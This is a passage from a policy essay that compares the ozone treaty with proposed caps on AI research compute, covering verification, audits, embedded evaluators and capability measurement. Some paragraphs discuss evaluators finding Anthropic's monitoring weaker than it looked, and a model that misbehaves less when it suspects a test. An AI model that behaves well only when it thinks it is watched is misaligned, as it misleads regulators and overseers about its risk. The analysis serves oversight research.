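Another route is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This spares the developer much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Distillation is better for catching up than for advancing the frontier, since the new model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. But it is a serious problem for a rule that limits the size of training runs, because a model trained below the limit could gain abilities from one trained above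 it. Several plans for compute caps would have developers serve more customers, which would also give imitators more answers to collect.

### How far labor can replace computing power

A cap on compute works poorly if companies can make up for it with more or better researchers. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu use a standard one for AI research:

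effort = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*K* is research compute, *L* is labor, and *γ* sets how much weight compute gets. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is zero, extra labor is useless without extra compute. When it is one, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), the same form as Greenblatt's. When it is above one, enough labor can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

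The table shows research effort, as a percentage of its original level, after compute is cut to a quarter. Both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity | Same labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 158% |
| 2.58 | 58% | 379% |

If labor stays the same, the cap slows research in every case. If automation multiplies labor by ten, the cap either keeps research at a quarter of its old level or fails completely, depending on the elasticity.

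Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well compute and employees substitute for each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But larger models need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

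These results come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

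The elasticity matters less if the extra labor is AI, because agents need compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a cap covers agents as well as experiments, as Larsen and Dean's does, a company can't multiply its labor by ten without taking compute from something else. A cap that covered only training and experiments would still let a company expand its labor by running more agents.

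Even a complete cap on compute may not stop AI research from speeding up, since better software lets the same chips do more research. Tadepalli examines a case close to a fixed cap, asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. For that to happen, AI must take over more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will slow progress. It must also do each task with less compute, or the company will not have enough agents. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to keep progress accelerating. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, and such a shortage would make acceleration harder.

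Cunningham and colleagues are slightly more reassuring about the present. In their model, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the recent gain at about 9 percent per point and think it is rising, though the staff survey they used probably overstates it.

If more capable models do sharply improve research, tightening a cap becomes very difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that AI better than top experts would do research ten times as fast as AI that merely automates coding, using the same compute. It also assumes, like Gan, that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. A regulator would then have to cut research compute by a factor of 100 to cancel the tenfold gain. A cap is therefore much more useful before AI reaches that level than after.

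### Was ozone an unusually easy problem?

In an online discussion that Dlal started, one commenter called ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies ran a few plants and could easily switch to other chemicals. Another replied that AI is concentrated too, because a handful of laboratories in one country make the frontier models.

Both have a point, but switching looked much harder beforehand than it does now. In the 1970s DuPont called restrictions impractical, and its later retreat from substitutes suggests that it really did believe they would be expensive. Ozone-depleting chemicals were easy to restrict mainly because of how the costs were distributed. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that a few powerful producers stood to gain, while millions of customers each paid slightly more. They doubted that climate policy would have similar conditions. Magraw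 (2008), replying to Sunstein, adds that a far broader range of activities causes climate change.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few leading producers, and like fossil fuels, it has many uses. It differs from both because much of the value of AI research comes from being ahead of someone else. Sunstein argues that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if no other country did. An AI company that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit of any reduction in risk and may lose its business. So the commenter is right that the treaty is weak evidence that AI limits would be cheap or popular, though having few leading producers would still make them easier to introduce.

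### Whether limits could create a market for safer methods

More hopefully, DuPont's experience suggests that safer ways of building AI may be neglected today for the same reason CFC substitutes were, which is that they cost more and nobody has to use them. A company that trained models whose reasoning people can reliably read, or had people check each step of automated research, would fall behind rivals that did neither. If a rule required every company to use such methods, the company best at them would have an advantage and might lobby for the rule, as DuPont eventually did.

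For this to work, the rule has to reward safety. A plain compute cap rewards efficiency, so it encourages methods that get more research out of the same compute, which weakens the cap. The ozone treaty's weights gave manufacturers a better incentive, because a tonne of HCFC-22 used up about a twentieth as much of a country's allowance as a tonne of CFC-11. An AI regulator could copy this by counting an hour of research by closely supervised agents as less than an hour by agents working unattended. No one has proposed such weights in detail, and they would be much harder to set than the treaty's. Chemists could measure how much ozone a chemical destroys, but nobody can yet say whether close supervision makes a research agent twice as safe or hardly safer at all.

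Poorly chosen weights would repeat the mistake with HFCs. Developers would adopt whatever scored well, such as models that write reassuring explanations of their reasoning, and the companies selling those models would defend the measure after its faults became clear. A regulator could reduce the danger by starting with small discounts and increasing them only for methods that outside researchers had tried and failed to defeat.

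## Whether compliance can be verified

A compute cap or a waiting period does little good if nobody can tell whether a company obeys it. The ozone treaty has managed without inspectors, and its parties mostly trust one another's figures. But large-scale cheating has happened at least twice, and scientists discovered the second case by measuring the air.

### National reports, and help before punishment

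Every government reports to the Ozone Secretariat each year how much of each controlled chemical its companies made, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year. The Secretariat uses them to calculate each country's production and consumption, then compares the results with that country's limits.

Compliance was easier to verify because only about 15 companies worldwide made CFCs. Most governments had a handful of plants to watch at most. Trade also left records in two countries, so officials could compare one country's exports with another's imports.

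In 1992 the parties adopted a permanent procedure for countries that miss a limit. Another government, the Secretariat or the country itself can bring a case to a committee of ten parties, which usually asks for an explanation and a plan with yearly targets. The parties can then offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals. They have nearly always tried help first.

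Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties supported international funding for its phase-out, but asked for regular data and restricted its exports. Foreign donors then paid to close the Russian plants, which stopped production by the end of 2000. A harsher response would have given other countries a reason not to report that they were going to miss a deadline.

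An AI regulator could treat a developer that reported its own breach the same way. But the procedure is much less useful against a government or company that hides a breach, because somebody has to discover it first.

### The smuggling of the 1990s

When developed countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, millions of their refrigerators and car air conditioners still used them. Developing countries could legally produce CFCs until 2010, and Russian plants were still making them. An American tax of more than $5 a pound made smuggling more profitable. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent of annual world use before the treaty. In Miami, customs officers reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

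Many smugglers labeled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which the treaty did not limit. New and recycled CFC-12 are the same molecule, so an officer could not easily disprove the label by testing a cylinder. AI chips pose the same problem, because an hour of computing looks very similar whether the company calls the work safety research or capabilities research.

In 1997 the parties agreed to require licenses for imports and exports. A customs officer could then ask for a permit, and governments could compare permits at both ends of a shipment. The licenses were only part of the reason the trade shrank, because owners also scrapped old equipment and legal production ended in more countries.

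### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 was mainly used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production from 2006 on, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but emissions should have slowly fallen.

Scientists can check this because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 52 years and spreads around the globe. They measure its concentration at remote stations and calculate

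emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down during the year

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes of a gas and one part in 52 breaks down each year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, new emissions of 60,000 tonnes must have made up the difference. This calculation doesn't require visiting a factory or trusting a government's report.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, from an average of 54,000 tonnes between 2002 and 2012. They thought leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation and suspected new, unreported production. Measurements in Hawaii suggested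 that the extra gas came from eastern Asia.

To find the source, Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan. CFC-11 concentrations there jumped when the wind came from polluted areas, and the researchers used wind models to trace the gas back. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no station close enough.

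Air measurements could not identify the companies using CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 of them admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government then increased inspections and enforcement.

CFC-11 emissions soon fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that the world had emitted 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 less than the year before and close to the level before the rise. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. But foam made during the rise still held between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes, which will leak out over decades.

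The case is often, and fairly, called a success, but the rise was not made public until five or six years after it began. Throughout that time, official figures showed almost no production. A verification system for AI that relied only on companies' reports could be just as wrong, and a five-year error would be far more serious.

### What could take the place of the air

Ozone-depleting chemicals can be measured in the atmosphere, but AI research leaves no such trace. Electricity use and waste heat show that a data center is busy but not what it is doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a new model on the same day.

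The nearest equivalent to the rise in CFC-11 might be a model far better than its developer's declared research could explain. Outside testers could notice this once the developer released the model. But a developer can keep its best model to itself, and a sudden improvement may come from a good idea rather than a violation.

AI rules so far have relied on self-reporting, the weaker half of the ozone system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all depended on companies' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

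### Compute disclosure step by step

Larsen and Dean propose compute disclosures that would begin with a log of everything a company's chips do. For each research job, the log would record who owns it, the type and number of chip-hours, the time, and the code and data. For jobs that run an existing model, it would also record which model and how much text it processed. The company would keep transcripts too, except where it has promised customers not to store them.

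Because agents now start much of the work, each job would also link to the agent that launched it and to any jobs that job launched. If a researcher asks an agent to speed up the training code and the agent runs 40 experiments overnight, an auditor could follow the links from each experiment back to the researcher's request.

The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and estimates how much compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare machines, broken machines, and new racks not yet in service. An auditor should want evidence for this category as well, since a false claim that chips were idle would hide any work they were doing.

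Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: checking that the company used its visible compute as it claims, and checking that it has no hidden compute. For the first, the auditor could pick jobs from the log and examine their code and data. For the second, the auditor could compare the log with the number of chips the company owns or rents. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logged and idle hours add up to only 31 million, it has to explain the missing 8 percent.

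The published report would give the overall shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of 30 exempt projects, weighted by size. If the company has mislabeled a share *f* of its exempt compute, the chance that at least one mislabeled project appears is

1 − (1 − *f*)^30

If the company has mislabeled 10 percent of the projects, the chance that a report includes at least one of them is 96 percent. If it has mislabeled 1 percent, the chance is 26 percent per report, but with a report every two weeks it exceeds 99.9 percent over a year. A reader still has to recognize the project as capabilities research from its description, which is harder.

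Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect that chief executives and boards facing real liability would check their numbers more carefully, but acknowledge that executives could still lie and that employees could deceive the executives.

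### What a 6 percent error would mean

Larsen and Dean admit that this basic system is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to evade it. They argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed design, so it needs testing on companies whose staff are trying to beat the audit.

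If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a firm that appears to comply with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent for capabilities research, which is 40 percent more than the rule allows. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, its research would go about 16 percent faster than the regulator intended, or 40 percent faster if agents did all the work. The excess is serious, but the firm would still be far below the 64 percent that Larsen and Dean's example company used before the cap. An audit with this error could confirm that a company had slowed down a lot, but it could not settle a dispute over two or three percentage points.

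### Why waiting periods need the same audit

Lifland argues that verifying a waiting period still requires almost the whole audit, even though the auditor only has to know which model the company is using for research. The auditor must confirm that none of the company's internal jobs run the restricted model, which means accounting for all the company's chips and separating internal work from work for customers.

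The company might also do restricted research through a customer account or with a newer model rented from a rival. elifland and romeo distinguish a wait that covers only internal use from one that also covers public release. Covering public release would make it harder for a company to use its own new model through a customer account, but customers would have to wait for the model too.

Even a rule that merely requires approval before large training runs works only if all the compute that could run them is monitored. Lifland therefore recommends building the disclosure system before choosing a limit. Lifland holds these views with medium confidence, but seems right on the main point, that a company could break any of these rules on unmonitored chips.

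### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits twice a year may miss things that all the employees know. To address this, Amodei's September plan proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace.

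Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, the evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gives information about compute as an example of commercially sensitive material. This is a problem for Larsen and Dean's plan, which depends on publishing that information.

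METR's reviews from before this arrangement show why outsiders are useful. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

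In the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk from misaligned models in these settings had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in the risk.

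The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than a careful reader of that version would have thought. This is the best evidence so far for giving evaluators private access. But the reviewers could still judge only what the company had chosen to write down.

By November METR had much more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and list much of what was missing. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was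 low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned something important from this but could not retrace METR's reasoning.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its reviews are hardly flattering, so there is little reason to doubt its honesty. The objection about access is harder to answer. A bank cannot end its supervisors' access, and an evaluator enforcing a cap would need the same legal protection.

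*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different worry, that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for safety cases but a smaller one for compute caps, which need only a count of chip-hours.

### Checks between rival states

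Companies in one country are subject to the same courts, but the United States and China would have to check each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to do this, including satellite images and chips that report their own use. The table combines several of these with mechanisms that Ansari reviews.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it reveals |
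|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | In use for nuclear sites | Location and rough size |
| Power monitoring | Approximate computing capacity | Ready for large sites | Electricity use over time |
| Customs and financial records | Large movements or purchases of chips | Similar checks exist for weapons and crime | Suppliers and spending |
| Data center inspections | Number and type of chips, and how they connect | Possible once states agree on access | Layout and hardware |
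| Interviews and document checks | What research teams are doing | Possible once states agree on access | Potentially the most valuable secrets |
| Taps on data center networks | Which models ran, and for what | Design stage | Ideally only the agreed answers |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations | Years of development | Operation counts |

Inspectors would first need to count chips, because every later check depends on knowing where the hardware is. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there, much as ozone treaty officials could start with the few plants that made CFCs. They could then track the chips to data centers and look for any that are missing. Older chips and chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

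Monitoring power use works best for large sites. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. One with 1,000 chips needs only a megawatt or two, about as much as many ordinary factories. Power figures also cannot distinguish AI training from climate modeling or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

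Software can do better if the data center cooperates. In one set of tests, classifiers recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be innocent if violations were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training, and the software classifies 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs correctly. It will catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others. Nobody has systematically tested its accuracy against an operator who is trying to fool it.

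Past treaties suggest that inspections and insiders matter at least as much as sensors. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed the violations. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret program that defectors later revealed. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers would be cheap to introduce, and Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with employees in case a government stops them from coming forward.

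AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run, comparing this to taking off from an airport without air traffic control noticing. The claim may well be true for a very large run in a known data center, but it is less convincing for small experiments or for a forbidden job running among thousands of permitted ones.

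### Checking work without seeing it

Inspectors who could read everything in a data center could also steal models, code and customers' data. A system that protects those secrets would make inspections much easier to accept. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes one that engineers could add to existing data centers:

1. Simple devices on the network cables capture evidence of the work that the chips do.
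2. The other country receives only signed hashes of this evidence, which do not reveal the contents but would expose any later change.
3. The other country picks some of the hashes at random and asks to check the work behind them.
4. The data center's owner supplies the original records to a sealed computer system, which reruns the work and compares the results.
5. The system releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on, such as whether the job used an approved model.

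Random checks are effective because a cheater has to escape every one of them. If a share *f* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* jobs, they will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one.

| Share of jobs that break the rules | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
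| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even the last figure is realistic. The calculation covers only jobs that the devices recorded, not any run in a hidden data center.

Inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the cheater hopes to gain. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion from forbidden research and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. A penalty above $20 billion should deter it. But there may be no penalty large enough to deter a state that expects a decisive military advantage, so the other side has to detect the work before the state gains that advantage.

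Checks could also raise false alarms, because a mismatch could come from faulty software or a stray error in a chip as well as from cheating. Inspectors couldn't treat every mismatch as a violation, or the agreement would soon collapse, but accepting every excuse would give cheaters an easy defense. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations. The ozone treaty's Secretariat and parties had a milder version of this problem with late or inconsistent national reports, but it was usually safe to wait for a correction.

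The proposal is a working draft. Its target cost is less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya wants to use existing components so that installation would take weeks or months. Guards and inspectors would still have to prevent tampering.

Metering built into the chips would take much longer. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. Tamper-resistant meters might need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. States that waited for these meters would wait until about 2032 at the earliest.

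### What can be checked now, and what may stay hidden

A government could begin now with checks that need little new technology. It could count the chips of its own leading developers, require logs, and put auditors with legal authority inside the companies. It could also work with another government to watch for large undeclared data centers. These checks should be enough to enforce a deep cut in a few known companies' research compute, though with the error that Larsen and Dean describe.

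*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a non-specialist, concludes that the technical tools for telling permitted from forbidden work inside a rival's data centers are not ready to deploy. An international pause today would probably mean switching data centers off and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they are off. Better tools would let countries switch the data centers back on for permitted uses. Countries would then give up much less under an agreement, even if one is technically possible without these tools.

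Inspectors may never be able to detect new ideas. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper, remember it when changing jobs, and test it after a cap ends. Small experiments are nearly as hard to find, because no inspector could search every office for 16 H100 chips. Running that many for a year provides about 140,000 chip-hours, which a company with a million such chips uses in less than nine minutes.

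How much this matters depends on whether improvements usually need large experiments. If they do, the regulator can concentrate on big sites. If a few chips are enough to find something as important as the transformer, no compute audit will maintain a slowdown for long. A prudent regulator would set the cap low enough to allow for this uncertainty. If a company became dangerous by using 21 percent of its compute for capabilities research, a 15 percent cap with a measurement error of six points would leave no margin for anything the auditors could not see.

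## Whether limits can be revised as fast as AI changes

An audit can show that a company is keeping to a 15 percent cap, but not whether 15 percent is still low enough. The ozone treaty's parties revised their limits repeatedly, and each revision took about a year to go from formal proposal to binding rule. That delay did limited harm because CFCs stay in the air for decades, but an AI company can release several new models in a year.

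METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which it calls the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) found that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The table shows how much time horizons would grow at the current pace during the ozone treaty's main intervals.

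| Ozone interval | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning about CFCs to the treaty, 1974–1987 | 13 years | 43 | about 10 trillion-fold |
| Treaty to first revision, 1987–1990 | 33 months | 9 | about 600-fold |
| Longest gap allowed between assessments | 4 years | 13 | about 10,000-fold |
| Expert panels' time to report | 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| London decision to binding limits | 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7-fold |
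| Standard wait before an adjustment takes effect | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |

During the six-month wait, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 86 hours, or two working weeks. Over a four-year assessment cycle, it would grow to about 140 years of full-time work. The larger figures are not literal forecasts, and a limit that worked would slow the growth. But governments that copied the ozone treaty's schedule would be basing rules on evidence about models that companies had replaced long ago.

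### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

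chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, 50 percent for an eight-hour task and 20 percent for a 32-hour task.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's whole job for a day. METR times people who know no more about each task than a new hire would, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program can check the answers, which is rarely true of ordinary work.

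METR is running short of tasks hard enough to test the newest AI models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a test of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. Soon after METR introduced the test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, AI would need 13 months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. In May 2026 METR warned that scores above 16 hours were unreliable.

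New benchmark tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November test includes much longer tasks than before, but that most of the human completion times are estimates.

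METR also added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Choosing what to study is among the last parts of AI research that people still do, so METR's measurements are weakest on an ability that matters a great deal for full automation.

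### Which measurement could drive revisions

Ozone scientists agreed on what to measure, chiefly atmospheric chlorine and the ozone column (the total ozone above a point on the ground). They could also calculate how much chlorine a proposed schedule would lead to, so governments could compare schedules before voting. AI has no comparable unit for capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Schwab, an AI governance researcher, credits the ozone treaty's success to specific, measurable indicators. Schwab wants legally binding capability thresholds for AI, but concedes that they have been hard to set because the technology changes so fast.

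Time horizons are the best-studied candidate, and their trend is more reliable than any single model's measured horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A rule that tightened a cap when models reached a 100-hour horizon could therefore take effect more than four months early or late.

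A rule based on the doubling time would avoid that error but introduce another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Models also do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined data published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the agents could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart for similar models were 33 and 41 times as long. Results vary greatly even within one company. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent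 of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

The share of research done by AI is easier to count. OpenAI already tracks how much its researchers use agents, what the agents cost compared with salaries, and how many experiments the researchers run. Larsen and Dean's proposed compute logs would provide similar figures for every company. But these figures measure activity rather than progress. Some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, and a regulator could not tell from that amount whether the agents had found anything useful.

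Research speedup measures progress itself, and Anthropic already uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated a twofold speedup, with a range from 1.3 to 3. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, concluded that it already had. If a treaty had tied a lower cap to this threshold, the company and the regulator could have argued for months about whether the cap applied.

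The number also depends on what counts as speedup. Cotra reasons that if overall capabilities are improving twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, researchers' labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. A threshold of "a fivefold speedup" could be far away or long past, depending on which of these it measures.

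Incident counts are easy to understand, but a rise in them is hard to interpret. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The count can rise because more people use AI or because companies report more honestly. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause an incident on purpose.

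Safety tests can mislead in a more dangerous way, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 4 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of its tests, the testers see misbehavior in 2 percent of them. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates but suspects 90 percent of its tests, they see only 0.4 percent. A regulator who relaxed limits because of this improvement would be responding to the model's skill at spotting tests.

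None of these measures is good enough to use alone. A cautious rule would tighten the limits if any one of them crossed a set threshold, and loosen them only if all of them looked safe.

### Who could serve as the assessment panel

METR has the most relevant experience, and it works much faster than the ozone panels. It typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon. For its study of Anthropic, it also received internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. A panel would need the same access. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

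But METR needs Anthropic's permission both to see the evidence and to publish it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could have a legal right to the data, but government ministers might want their own country's companies to win. Rival states would trust an international panel more, though they would have to show foreign experts some of their most valuable secrets.

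The best arrangement probably combines a public body with legal access, outside scientists from several countries to check its methods, and a separate group of governments to make the decisions. The panel should publish as much of its data as it can. Naam could challenge METR-based forecasts because OpenAI and Google had released their own figures, but could not do the same for Anthropic.

The panel should also base its advice more on recent measurements than on forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

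### Ways to revise sooner

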